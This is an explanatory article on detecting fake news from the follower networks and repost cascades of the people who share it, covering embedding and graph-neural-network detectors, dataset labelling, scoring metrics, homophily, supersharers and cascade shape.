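# Detecting fake news from the follower networks of the people who share it

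## Follower networks, false stories and how detectors are scored

Network-based fake news detection is the attempt to tell false news stories from true ones by looking at the social media accounts that share them and the connections among those accounts, with little or no use of the stories' wording. Researchers built most of these detectors between 2018 and 2022 on data from Twitter (now X), which then let outsiders download lists of who followed whom. Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019) give the usual argument for the approach in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*. Text classifiers depend on the language a story is written in, and a careful liar can write a false story that looks genuine, but a single user can hardly control how a story spreads.

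In November 2015 the website ReportQuickly published an article claiming that 234 people had died after eating Patti's Sweet Potato Pie, a Walmart dessert named after the singer Patti LaBelle. The article blamed pufferfish poison and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The fact-checking site Snopes (2015) rated the claim false the next day. *Leveraging Users' Social Network Embeddings for Fake News Detection on Twitter* (Su, Macdonald and Ounis, 2022) included the story, with 227 associated tweets, among the 1,054 articles it used to test a detector called UNES. UNES correctly classified the story as fake, while a BERT language model fine-tuned for the same task classified it as genuine.

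UNES is a network-only detector that receives connections among accounts and no text. For the pie story, its input was the set of accounts that had tweeted the link, plus up to 5,000 followers and 5,000 "friends" for each of them. The input did not include the article's content or the publisher's name. It also left out what people wrote when they tweeted the link, so someone who posted the article to mock it counted the same as someone who believed it. The hope is that people who share false stories tend to be close together in the network.

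A single example proves little. Su and colleagues list six stories that only UNES classified correctly and six that only BERT did. The stories UNES got wrong include a false one headlined "Peanut Butter and Jelly Deemed Racist" and a true one about an award for Caitlyn Jenner. Su and colleagues suspect that such controversies attract people with all kinds of views, which leaves no distinct group for UNES to detect.

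### Followers, followees and cascades

A sharer is a user who posted or reposted a given story. If account C follows account B, C is B's follower and B is C's followee. Two accounts that follow each other form a mutual follow. Twitter's data interface called followees "friends", but Su and colleagues define friends as mutual follows, so the word's meaning depends on the paper.

The follower network is the graph that has accounts as its nodes and a directed link for every follow. Its adjacency matrix holds the same information as a square table. Here are four accounts, with a 1 wherever the account in the row follows the account in the column:

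| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Row D shows that D follows B and C. Column B shows B's three followers. Only A and B follow each other, so a matrix of mutual follows would keep just their two 1s. Real matrices are nearly all zeros. Monti and colleagues collected 202,375 users with about 2.4 million links among them, which leaves well over 99.9% of the cells at zero.

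A cascade is the tree made of one original post and all its reposts. A story usually spreads through many cascades, most of them tiny. In the data of Monti and colleagues, each web address had about 141 cascades, and the average cascade held 2.79 tweets.

Platforms rarely supply the tree. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, explain that Twitter, Bluesky and similar services typically credit every repost to the original poster. Suppose A posts a story at 9:00, and B, C and D repost it at 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30. The platform's record links all three directly to A. If C and D don't follow A, they probably saw the story elsewhere, and researchers use the follower network to guess where. *Determining the Veracity of Rumours on Twitter* (2016) links C to B only if C follows B and reposted later. Monti and colleagues add a rule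 for choosing among several candidates, which *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (2021) also uses. The rule links each account to the most recent earlier sharer it follows or, if it follows none of them, to the sharer with the most followers.

On the four accounts above, that rule gives a chain from A to B to C to D. But D also follows B, who has three followers to C's one. If we assume that popular accounts are more likely to be the source, we would attach D to B instead, and the tree would be one step shallower. To measure how much such choices matter, DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt cascades under nine settings of the two assumptions, recency and popularity, and ranked accounts by how many reposts each had prompted. They then compared this ranking with the one from the platform's raw record, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they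 are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky. People outside the platforms can't tell which reconstruction is right.

### Text, repost paths and follower links

A detector can use the text of the story and the posts about it, the path of reposts, or the follower links between users, which exist before and after the story spreads. The last two overlap because the repost path in most datasets is an estimate that researchers made using follower links.

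Most papers mix several kinds of evidence. Monti and colleagues fed their model four groups of features: user profiles, user activity, the story's network and spread, and the words of the tweets. They also linked two tweets if either tweet's author followed the other's or if the news seemed to have passed between them. *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2023) tabulates nearly forty graph-based models. Only four entries show follow links among accounts, always alongside other kinds of links, such as citations between news outlets. Good results from "graph-based" detection are therefore weak evidence about follower networks in particular.

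High benchmark scores may not be evidence that the graphs help. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (Karn and Jensen, 2025) examined the two most popular benchmarks, PolitiFact and GossipCop, where each story is a small repost graph and each node carries numbers that a language model computed from text. On GossipCop, a plain neural network that ignored every link reached 90.8% accuracy. Four graph models scored between 91.2% and 91.7%, and a fifth scored 96.1%. When Karn and Jensen rewired the links at random, accuracy stayed above 90%. At least on this benchmark, most of the accuracy came from the text.

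### From links to numbers

A classifier needs a short list of numbers for each account, but a row of the adjacency matrix is long and almost all zeros. An embedding replaces each row with a short list, chosen so that similarly connected accounts get similar lists. DeepWalk, the simplest method that Su and colleagues tried, follows links at random from each account, for up to 80 steps at a time and up to ten times per account. It then treats each walk like a sentence and each account like a word, and adjusts the lists until an account's list predicts which other accounts appear near it in the walks. Accounts that often appear in the same parts of walks end up with similar lists, here of 64 numbers. No single number means anything by itself, and this stage doesn't use true or false labels. UNES adds up the lists of a story's sharers, and a final layer, trained on labelled stories, uses the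 total to classify the story as true or false. A story with 500 sharers gives larger totals than one with 20, so the total reflects how many people shared the story as well as who they were.

A graph neural network (GNN) gets its numbers differently, by repeatedly combining each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. One round is easy to do by hand. Give account A the number 1, because it once shared a story that a fact-checker rated false, and give the others 0. Now let each account take the average of its own number and those of its followees. B averages its 0 with A's 1 and gets 0.5. A averages its 1 with B's 0 and also gets 0.5. C and D follow nobody with a number above 0, so they stay where they are. A second round starts from the new values:

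| Account | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Information travels one link per round. After two rounds, C has a quarter of a mark against it, though it has shared nothing false and does not follow A.

Real GNNs keep many numbers per node, and after each average they apply learned weights, then a simple nonlinear function. The common variants differ mainly in how they average. A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses fixed proportions that depend on how many links each node has. A graph attention network (GAT) learns which neighbours to weight more heavily. GraphSAGE samples each node's neighbours and can produce lists of numbers for accounts absent during training. Cluster-GCN cuts a large graph into pieces to reduce computation.

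### What counts as a false story

Researchers use the terms for false stories inconsistently. In *A Survey of Fake News*, Zhou and Zafarani (2020) define fake news broadly as false news and narrowly as intentionally false news published by a news outlet. They use "misinformation" for false information whatever its author's motive, and "disinformation" for false information meant to mislead. Gong and colleagues define a rumour as unverified information that may prove true or false, but note that many studies use "rumour" and "fake news" interchangeably. Monti and colleagues apply "fake news" to both deliberate and accidental falsehoods. The broad definition fits the data best because the datasets record verdicts on truth but seldom record intent.

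Those verdicts come from fact-checkers or from ratings of whole outlets. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, rates statements on six levels from True to Pants on Fire, which is for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. In *Fake news*, Sherman (2017) gave Pants on Fire to a headline saying that Barack Obama's daughter Sasha had crashed her new car into a lake. The same headline is among Su and colleagues' test stories. Snopes applies each rating to the exact wording of a claim (*Fact Check Ratings*).

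To turn rated claims into labelled articles, Monti and colleagues discarded claims with ambiguous verdicts such as "mixed", collected the web addresses the fact-checkers had cited, and had trained annotators decide whether each page supported or denied the claim. They labelled a page false if it supported a false claim and true if it denied one.

Rating an outlet takes less work than rating its articles, because one decision labels thousands of them, but it judges the outlet rather than any particular article. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes nine pass-or-fail criteria that add up to 100 points. Not publishing false content at a significant level is worth 22 points, and other criteria reward practices such as correcting errors, labelling advertising clearly and naming owners. A site that failed only the criterion on false content would still score 78, which NewsGuard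 calls "Generally Credible", although that failure can also make the site fail the next criterion and bring its score down to 60. NewsGuard does not score satire sites at all. ReportQuickly, the source of the pie story, described itself as a mix of real and satirical news, so any single label for the site would be wrong about some of its articles. A researcher at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute, notes that NewsGuard and its peers tend to agree about outlets, but this agreement does not settle whether a particular article is true.

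Some datasets label false stories one by one but true stories by their publisher, and this is easy to miss. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) took its false celebrity stories from GossipCop, a site that scored individual stories from 0 to 10, and kept those below 5. GossipCop had few true stories, so *FakeNewsNet* took every article from the entertainment site E! Online and labelled it real. A detector trained on this data might score just as well by learning to recognise E! Online's readers. Detectors that use follower networks are especially prone to this, because an outlet's audience changes much more slowly than its stories do.

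### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a detector judges 100 stories, of which 20 are false:

| | Detector says false | Detector says true |
|---|---|---|
| **False stories (20)** | 15 | 5 |
| **True stories (80)** | 10 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 85 out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged stories that are false, 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of false stories that the detector flagged, 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

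Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when one class is much larger. True stories made up about 83% of the web addresses in the data of Monti and colleagues, so a program that answered "true" every time would have scored 83% without detecting any false stories. Precision, by contrast, drops as false stories become rarer. F1 depends on which class it is calculated for. The 0.67 above is for the false stories, and the same calculation for the true stories gives 0.90. Papers that report "macro" F1, as Su and colleagues do, average the two, which would give 0.78 for the same detector.

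All of these measures need a yes-or-no answer for each story, but most detectors produce a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't need a cut-off. It is the chance that a random false story gets a higher score than a random true one. If two false stories score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the false story has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

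AUC has to be calculated from a classifier's scores. If it is calculated from yes-or-no answers, it equals the average of the recall for the two classes (macro recall), which is usually lower. Something like this seems to have happened to Su and colleagues, whose text-only classifiers have an AUC and a macro recall that match to four decimal places (0.5595 for BERT on article text, for example). Their best network models have AUCs near 0.75 that do not match their recall. Part of the gap between the text and network models may therefore come from how AUC was calculated, so accuracy or F1 is the safer comparison.

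## Why the people who share a story say something about it

A detector that receives only a list of sharers can beat guessing only if false stories and true stories attract different people. The usual argument that they do starts from people's tendency to follow accounts that resemble their own, which means that people who follow each other see and share many of the same stories. If some circles share false stories more often than others do, the sharers of a false story will tend to come from the same few parts of the follower network, which a detector can learn to recognize. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (Shu, Awadallah and colleagues, 2019) uses this reasoning to train a detector, assuming that connected users have similar interests in news and that the spreaders of fake and real news may form different communities. Each step of the argument depends on how people behave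 and can fail on a particular platform or for a particular story.

### Homophily, influence and common exposure

Suppose Maya follows Tom, and both post the story about the poisoned pie. One explanation is homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. In that case, Maya followed Tom because they both liked celebrity gossip, and each would have come across the story without the other. Another is social influence, meaning Maya posted the story because she saw Tom post it. A third is common exposure, meaning both read ReportQuickly, or both follow another account that posted the link, and neither affected the other.

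A 2021 field experiment on Twitter by Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (2026), found that shared partisanship made people much more likely to form ties, which is evidence that people choose their connections by similarity. But homophily and influence also reinforce each other. In a simulation described in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026), each user may replace a link to a neighbour with different preferences with a link to someone more similar. Clusters form with no outside manipulation. Users within a cluster receive similar signals about which sources to trust, which strengthen their existing beliefs, and they then imitate a narrower range of preferences. A simulation can't establish how much of this happens on real platforms, but it illustrates why a single snapshot of who follows whom won't reveal whether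 Maya and Tom were alike before they connected or grew alike afterwards.

A detector doesn't have to distinguish between the three cases, because in each one Maya's and Tom's posts are correlated, and the link between them helps predict what each will share.

Anyone who wants to reduce the spread of the story needs to know why Tom and Maya both shared it. Deleting Tom's post stops Maya only if she was copying him. If they both got the story from ReportQuickly, it makes more sense to act against the site. If they both like this kind of story, Maya will soon find another one.

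The way false stories spread can depend on a platform's rules. During the 2020 US election, Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages that had collected two fact-checking strikes within 90 days and of Groups that had collected three, but the rule didn't cover ordinary profiles. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), by a team of academics and Meta employees, examined the posts that US users had reshared at least 100 times. Ordinary users had started 89% of the roughly 114,000 posts that fact-checkers rated false. These posts travelled along long chains from person to person, while other posts spread mainly through Pages. The team thinks the gap in the rule is the likely reason. A detector trained on data from those months could have used this pattern without any explanation of its cause, but the pattern might well have changed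 as soon as Facebook changed the rule.

What people are exposed to seems to explain a good deal of what they share. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched Twitter accounts to US voter registration records to build a panel of 16,442 people. They collected the panel's tweets from August to early December 2016, and used a sample of tweets from the accounts each person followed to estimate what that person could have seen. They then excluded the most extreme 1% of the panel and estimated how likely the rest were to share a political link they had been exposed to. When the source matched a person's politics, the likelihood of sharing did not differ significantly between fake and other sources, or between liberals and conservatives. People were mostly less likely to share links from sources on the other side.

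People with no special taste for falsehood may share false stories because they see more of them and the stories suit their politics. This helps a detector based on follower links, because the accounts people followed largely determined what they saw on Twitter in 2016. But the detector may then be detecting political affiliation rather than falsehood.

### From sharers to odds

Suppose the follower network has two communities, A and B. Community A contains 70% of the people who share false stories and 30% of the people who share true ones. Five people share a new story, four from A and one from B. How likely is the story to be false?

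The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the story is false divided by the probability that it is true. A sharer from A is 70/30, or 7/3, times as likely if the story is false as if it is true, so each sharer from A multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each sharer from B multiplies them by 3/7. The one sharer from B cancels one of the four from A, which leaves a factor of (7/3)³, or about 12.7. If the story was as likely to be false as true beforehand, the odds are now 12.7 to 1 and the probability that it is false is 12.7/13.7, or 93%.

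The probability that a story is false depends heavily on how common false stories are. About 17% of the web addresses in the data of Monti and colleagues led to false stories, and at that rate the same five sharers imply a 72% probability that the story is false. If only one story in a hundred is false, the probability is 11%.

The calculation also assumes that the five people decided independently once we know whether the story is true. People who follow each other often don't. Suppose that three of the sharers from A follow the fourth, Maya, and that each had an 80% chance of sharing the story just because she did. Someone who copies Maya always belongs to her community, while someone who doesn't is as likely to come from A as any other sharer. Given that Maya is in A, the chance that a follower who shares the story is also in A is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 for a false story and 0.8 +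 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 for a true one. Each follower therefore multiplies the odds that the story is false by 0.94/0.86, or 1.09, instead of 2.33. The three together multiply the odds by 1.31. The effects of Maya and the sharer from B cancel out, so the final probability that the story is false is 57%, down from 93%.

UNES has this problem because it gives four friends the same total as four strangers with the same lists of numbers. Training can reduce every sharer's weight to correct for copying on average, but it can't identify which sharers copied. Follow links among the sharers would help, since a link from one sharer to an earlier one is a reason to count the later one less. But follow links would miss common exposure, as when four strangers who look independent in the follower network all clicked the same link in the same newsletter.

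### A few accounts share most of the false stories

Real sharing of false stories is extremely uneven, unlike in the two-community example, which treats everyone in A alike. In the panel that Grinberg and colleagues studied, 0.1% of people, or about 16 accounts, made 79.8% of the shares from fake news sources, and 1% of people received 80% of the exposure to those sources. The typical heavy sharer tweeted 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 times for the typical panel member, and Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of the heavy sharers' accounts were partly automated.

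Sixteen accounts are too few to describe with any confidence. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) repeated the exercise for the 2020 election with 664,391 registered voters. This time 2,107 people, 0.3% of the panel, accounted for 80% of the tweets linking to fake news sources. They were on average 58 years old, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. At most 7.1% looked like bots. About three quarters of their tweets were retweets, and the researchers concluded that most of the volume came from people persistently retweeting by hand.

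Supersharers had a large audience for such a small group. Of the panel members whose follow links the researchers had, 5.2%, or roughly 33,000 people, followed at least one supersharer directly. Supersharers supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower, and for 11.3% of their followers they were the only source of it. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest that limiting retweets, or taking measures aimed at supersharers, could remove a lot of exposure while affecting very few people. The difference between influence and homophily matters here, because followers would still have the three quarters of available fake news that came from other accounts, and those who wanted more could replace a supersharer with someone similar.

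Concentration is useful for a detector because the same accounts turn up repeatedly, so knowing a small number of them helps with many stories. Even so, one supersharer is weak evidence about one story. The average supersharer posted 15.9 political links a day, of which 2.8, or about 18%, went to fake news sources. For the whole panel, the share on an average day was 7.0%. Going from 7% to 18% multiplies the odds that a link goes to a fake news source by roughly 2.8, not far from the 7/3 in the example above. Both studies also labelled outlets rather than articles.

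Researchers have since found similar concentration on other platforms, though each group counted something different. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025) recorded public activity for eight weeks around the platform's opening in February 2024. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Conspiratorial Claims and Institutional Distrust in Canada's Online Ecosystem* (2026) covers 14 million posts on X, TikTok, Instagram and Bluesky. Romania Insider's *Majority of fake news on Romanian TikTok generated by only 10 accounts* (2026) reports an analysis by OPSCII, a research institute. The Facebook row in the table comes from a smaller panel of volunteers within the study of the 2020 election.

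| Source | Platform | Most active accounts | What they accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| González-Bailón and colleagues | Facebook, US, 2020 | Under 1% of users | Most content that fact-checkers rated false |
| Nogara and colleagues | Bluesky, 2024 | 10 accounts | 62% of links to low-credibility sites |
| Media Ecosystem Observatory | Four platforms, Canada, 2023–2025 | 100 accounts | 68% of posts supporting any of eight conspiracy claims |
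| Romania Insider | TikTok, Romania, 2026 | 10 accounts | 76% of engagement with disinformation narratives |

The last two rows are the weakest evidence. The Canadian study started from a list of 4,501 politicians, influencers, news organisations and other public bodies, so it left out ordinary users. The Romanian figure measures engagement, which a few popular accounts would probably dominate on any subject.

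The definition of a misinformation spreader also matters. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) counts any account as a "creator" if at least 20% of its tweets were misleading. This rule ignores how much each account posted, so it covers 8% of users, a far larger group than the supersharers. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) ranks accounts by their potential to spread misinformation and finds that influential accounts that write viral original posts dominate the top places, whereas the supersharers of 2020 were mostly retweeters. These findings are compatible because the ranking reflects how far an account's own posts travel, while supersharers are identified by how many links they pass on. A network-only detector that weights every sharer equally ignores both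 reach and volume.

Follower counts may also understate how far false posts reach. Science Feedback (2026) compared European accounts that repeatedly post false or misleading information with credible accounts that have audiences of similar size. The low-credibility accounts received about 10 times as much engagement per post on X and about 11 times as much on YouTube. The ratio on X was about 4 in the previous measurement.

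### Do the sharers of false stories cluster?

Even if a few accounts share most of the false stories, those accounts aren't necessarily close together in the network. Ten prolific accounts could be scattered across it, with no connections in common.

Monti and colleagues drew the best-known picture of clustering. They first gave each user a credibility score, the proportion of true stories among those the user had shared minus the proportion of false ones. Someone who shared three true stories and one false one scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. They then drew part of the network with a layout method that pulls linked accounts together and pushes the rest apart, colouring reliable users blue and unreliable users red. The blue and red users formed two communities. Monti and colleagues took this as a sign that each kind of user mostly connects with its own kind, and left a deeper study to others.

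The map is suggestive, but many neighbours would match in colour even if the labels "true" and "false" were assigned to the stories at random. An account that shared only one story must score +1 or −1. Followers often repost stories from the people they follow, so two linked accounts often have a story in common, which pushes both scores in the same direction. A better test would reassign the labels at random many times and check whether linked accounts match more often under the real labels.

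Grinberg and colleagues have firmer evidence, though it concerns audiences rather than follow links. They connected two news sites if a statistically significant number of people had been exposed to both, then grouped the sites using three clustering methods. In one conservative-leaning group, 68.8% of the sites were fake news sources, compared with 3.6% in the mainstream group. Of the people exposed to at least two links from fake sources, 95.6% had received them from at least two different sites, an overlap that the clustering argument depends on.

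The same people still saw mostly mainstream news. The mainstream group supplied 72% of the political links reaching people on the extreme right and 86% of those reaching people on the extreme left. This reassured Grinberg and colleagues about echo chambers. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) describes an echo chamber as a group of like-minded users who mostly interact with each other and so strengthen their shared views.

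Researchers disagree about how common echo chambers are, and their findings depend heavily on method. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies. Those that measured homophily or used computational methods on platform data often supported the idea, while surveys and studies of everything people see across different media tended to challenge it. An earlier review of 55 studies by Terren and Borge found the same split, with clear evidence of echo chambers in records of online behaviour but not in people's own reports. Dubois and Blank, cited in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), argue that the echo chamber is overstated because political interest and varied media habits weaken it. A 2023 *Nature* paper, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that like-minded sources on Facebook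 were prevalent but not polarizing.

Most of these objections matter little for detectors. A detector can work whether or not like-minded sources polarize people, as long as those sources are prevalent. It also doesn't need anyone to be isolated, only groups that see and share false stories at different rates. In the 2016 data, 64.2% of the links reaching the extreme right from outside the mainstream group came from the conservative group with many fake sources, against 8.0% for the extreme left. That works out to roughly 18% of everything people on the extreme right saw and about 1% for the extreme left. Both groups got most of their news from the mainstream, but a classifier could still tell them apart.

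Well-connected accounts on X do not seem to share worse news than ordinary ones. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) compared about 9,700 randomly chosen users with about 9,100 accounts that those users had retweeted. The retweeted accounts are better connected on average, and their posts were seen about 175 times as often. The median NewsGuard score of the outlets they linked to was 91.25, against 90 for the random users, a negligible difference. Scores varied far more with the outlets' political orientation. In the well-connected group, the middle half of scores ran from 87.5 to 100 for links to left-leaning outlets and from 20 to 69.5 for links to right-leaning ones. The comparison is a little loose, because the random users' tweets go back to 2015 and the others cover only five months of 2024. Still, it suggests that a detector should look at which neighbourhood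 an account belongs to rather than how central the account is.

### When the signal should appear and when it should vanish

The odds example gives a way to say how different the communities have to be. With the 70/30 split, a sharer of a false story comes from A seven times in ten and adds ln(7/3), about 0.85, to the logarithm of the odds. Three times in ten the sharer comes from B and subtracts the same amount. The average gain is 0.34 per sharer. Reaching odds of 12.7 from even odds takes 2.54, so it takes about eight independent sharers on average (the five in the example were a lucky draw). The number grows quickly as the communities become more alike:

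| Share from A among sharers of false / true stories | Factor for each sharer from A | Independent sharers needed, on average, to reach 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 2.33 | 8 |
| 60% / 40% | 1.50 | 31 |
| 55% / 45% | 1.22 | 127 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | No number is enough |

People within a cascade often copy one another, so a detector that sees one small cascade has evidence from perhaps one or two independent sharers. A detector that sees all of a story's cascades has evidence from far more, unless the people who started them all got the story from the same source.

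Communities can also be real and easy to find without differing in how often they share false stories. On Bluesky, Nogara and colleagues linked accounts that reposted each other and found five large communities containing 87% of users. The largest was Japanese-speaking and mostly posted explicit art and cartoons. Two were English-speaking and focused on art, and two were left-leaning political groups, one English-speaking and one German-speaking. An embedding of this network would capture language and taste in art well. But only 0.08% of posts linked to low-credibility sites, and only 0.13% of users had posted such a link, so a classifier would have had very few examples to learn whether any community shared more of them.

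Even on a platform with sharply divided communities, some stories attract everyone, as the one about peanut butter and jelly probably did. If people from A and B share such a story in equal numbers, the evidence from the two groups cancels out, and another thousand sharers in the same proportions would not change the odds that it is fake.

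## What the shape of a network shows without text or names

When a story's sharers come equally from every community, their communities are no evidence of whether it is true, but the way it spread might be. A detector can work from the tree of reposts alone, using its size, how far it reached from the first post and how it branched, without the wording of the posts or any information about the people who shared them.

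Suppose P posts a rumour, Q and R repost it from P, and S and T repost it from Q. This cascade has a size of 5, the number of accounts in it. Its depth is 2, the number of reposts in its longest chain. Its maximum breadth, the largest number of accounts at the same distance from P, is also 2. Its structural virality is the average distance between two of its accounts. The ten possible pairs are 18 links apart in total, which gives 1.8. Two other cascades of the same size mark the extremes:

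| Five-account cascade | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: everyone reposts from P | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Fork: the example above | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Chain: each account reposts from the one before | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |

According to *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, low structural virality suggests that most people reposted the original post directly, while high structural virality suggests that it passed from person to person.

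### False rumours spread farther on Twitter

The best-known comparison is *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). They searched Twitter posts from 2006 to 2017 for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, then collected the retweets of the tweet each reply answered. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, in which about 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times.

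They reconstructed the trees using Twitter's full follower network, which outsiders could not see. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that such reconstructions have more room for error in larger cascades, because each new post has more possible parents.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones in every category of news. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. The researchers removed bots before the analysis, and adding them back did not change the main conclusions. Fact-checkers might choose unusual rumours, so three students also checked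 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The pattern was nearly the same in the cascades where the students agreed on the verdict.

Much of this evidence concerns the largest cascades. Knowing that a few false rumours reach 100,000 people doesn't help much in classifying a rumour with six retweets. The averages also mix how many people a rumour reached with the shape of the tree it formed as it spread.

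### Matching cascades by size

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, separated shape from size by comparing true and false cascades of equal size. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*, Ugander explains that a story that reaches many people has to spread broadly, deeply or both, so the useful question is whether false news spreads more broadly or deeply than true news at the same size. They found that it mostly doesn't. Bourbon and Murimi (2022), in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion*, quote the finding that size explains the earlier differences in structure and timing "almost entirely". Juul and Ugander attribute the difference in size mainly to how infectious the two kinds of news are. Differences in shape among cascades of videos, images, news and petitions remained after the same matching,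 so the method can detect such differences where they exist.

A simple model shows how infectiousness alone could produce all the gaps. Let each account that posts a rumour prompt a random number of direct reposts, with a Poisson distribution and an average of m. The chance that an account prompts exactly k reposts is then e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The n accounts in a tree prompted n − 1 reposts between them, so multiplying their chances together gives the probability of that exact tree:

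e^(−mn) × m^(n−1) ÷ (the product of all the k! terms)

In the probability of a tree, the infectiousness m appears only in combination with the size n, so it cancels when we compare two trees of the same size. The average cascade has 5 accounts when m is 0.8 and 10 when m is 0.9, but among cascades of exactly 5 accounts, a chain is 24 times as likely as a star at either value. If false rumours differed from true ones only in having a higher m, they would be deeper and broader on average, but a detector that knew a cascade's size would learn nothing more from its shape.

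Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, found a departure from this model in the same Twitter data. Retweeting declined with each step from the original post, but more slowly for false rumours than for true ones, even after they controlled for differences between users and between cascades. Retweeting also declined with time, but faster for false rumours. If false rumours lose infectiousness more slowly with depth, they should produce somewhat deeper trees than true rumours of the same size, though the effect may be too small to matter much.

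Loose matching doesn't settle whether misinformation and accurate information spread in different shapes. Safarnejad, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparación de las estructuras de difusión de información errónea y verídica*, compared 266 popular tweets containing misinformation about the Zika virus with 458 accurate ones chosen for similar dates and retweet counts. The median structural virality was 6.49 for the misinformation and 2.62 for the accurate tweets. But the median sizes in their table were 263 and 141 respectively, so the groups still differed in size by almost a factor of two. The article's text contradicts the table by describing the misinformation cascades as the smaller ones.

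### Four patterns among the sharers

The people who share a story can be connected by follow links as well as by reposts. In *Network-based Fake News Detection*, Zhou and Zafarani (2019) mapped the follow links among all the users who had shared a story, whether or not they had reposted it from one another. They described each network with well over a hundred numbers, grouped into four patterns that they expected to distinguish false stories. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that received only that pattern's numbers.

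| Pattern | Expected difference for false stories | Examples of features | Accuracy, PolitiFact / BuzzFeed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spreaders | More users share them | Number of sharers, their average susceptibility, how central they are | 89.1% / 80.8% |
| Farther distance | They reach more distant users | Longest and average distance between sharers | 63.9% / 67.8% |
| Stronger engagement | Each sharer posts them more often | Posts per sharer, proportion of posts from susceptible users | 89.8% / 80.7% |
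| Denser networks | Their sharers are more closely connected | Links per sharer, linked groups of three, number of communities | 74.6% / 68.7% |

Zhou and Zafarani's features run from single accounts up to the whole network. For single accounts, they measured centrality in several ways, such as the number of followers among the other sharers. For pairs, they calculated density by dividing the number of follow links by the number of possible pairs. The four accounts in the adjacency matrix near the start have five links and six possible pairs, so their density is 0.83. For groups of three connected users, they counted twelve arrangements of "susceptible" and "normal" members. They counted communities with the Louvain algorithm, a standard way of dividing a network into closely connected groups.

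Two of the patterns, higher density and longer distances between sharers, would not usually be expected together. Adding links to a fixed group of accounts can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them, so a denser network should usually be more compact. False stories can easily show both patterns if they have more sharers, in which case the patterns partly reflect network size. Dividing the number of links by the number of pairs of sharers doesn't remove the effect of size. If every sharer follows two others, density is 0.44 among 10 sharers and 0.04 among 100.

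### Susceptibility and the risk of a leak

The strongest features depend on what Zhou and Zafarani call a user's susceptibility, the proportion of false stories among all the stories the user has shared:

S = false stories shared ÷ (false stories shared + true stories shared)

A second version of susceptibility counts posts instead of stories, so someone who posted one true story once and one false story three times scores 0.75 instead of 0.5. Monti and colleagues' credibility score is the first version rescaled to 1 − 2S. Users above a threshold count as susceptible and the rest as normal. A threshold of 0.5 worked best with the full set of features.

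This measure can easily leak the labels that a classifier is supposed to predict. If a user has shared only one story in the data and the calculation includes that story's label, the user's susceptibility is 1 when the story is false and 0 when it is true, so a classifier can infer the label from the score. To prevent this, Zhou and Zafarani recalculated susceptibility from the training stories alone each time they divided the stories into training and test sets. They gave users with no training history the threshold value to mark their susceptibility as unknown.

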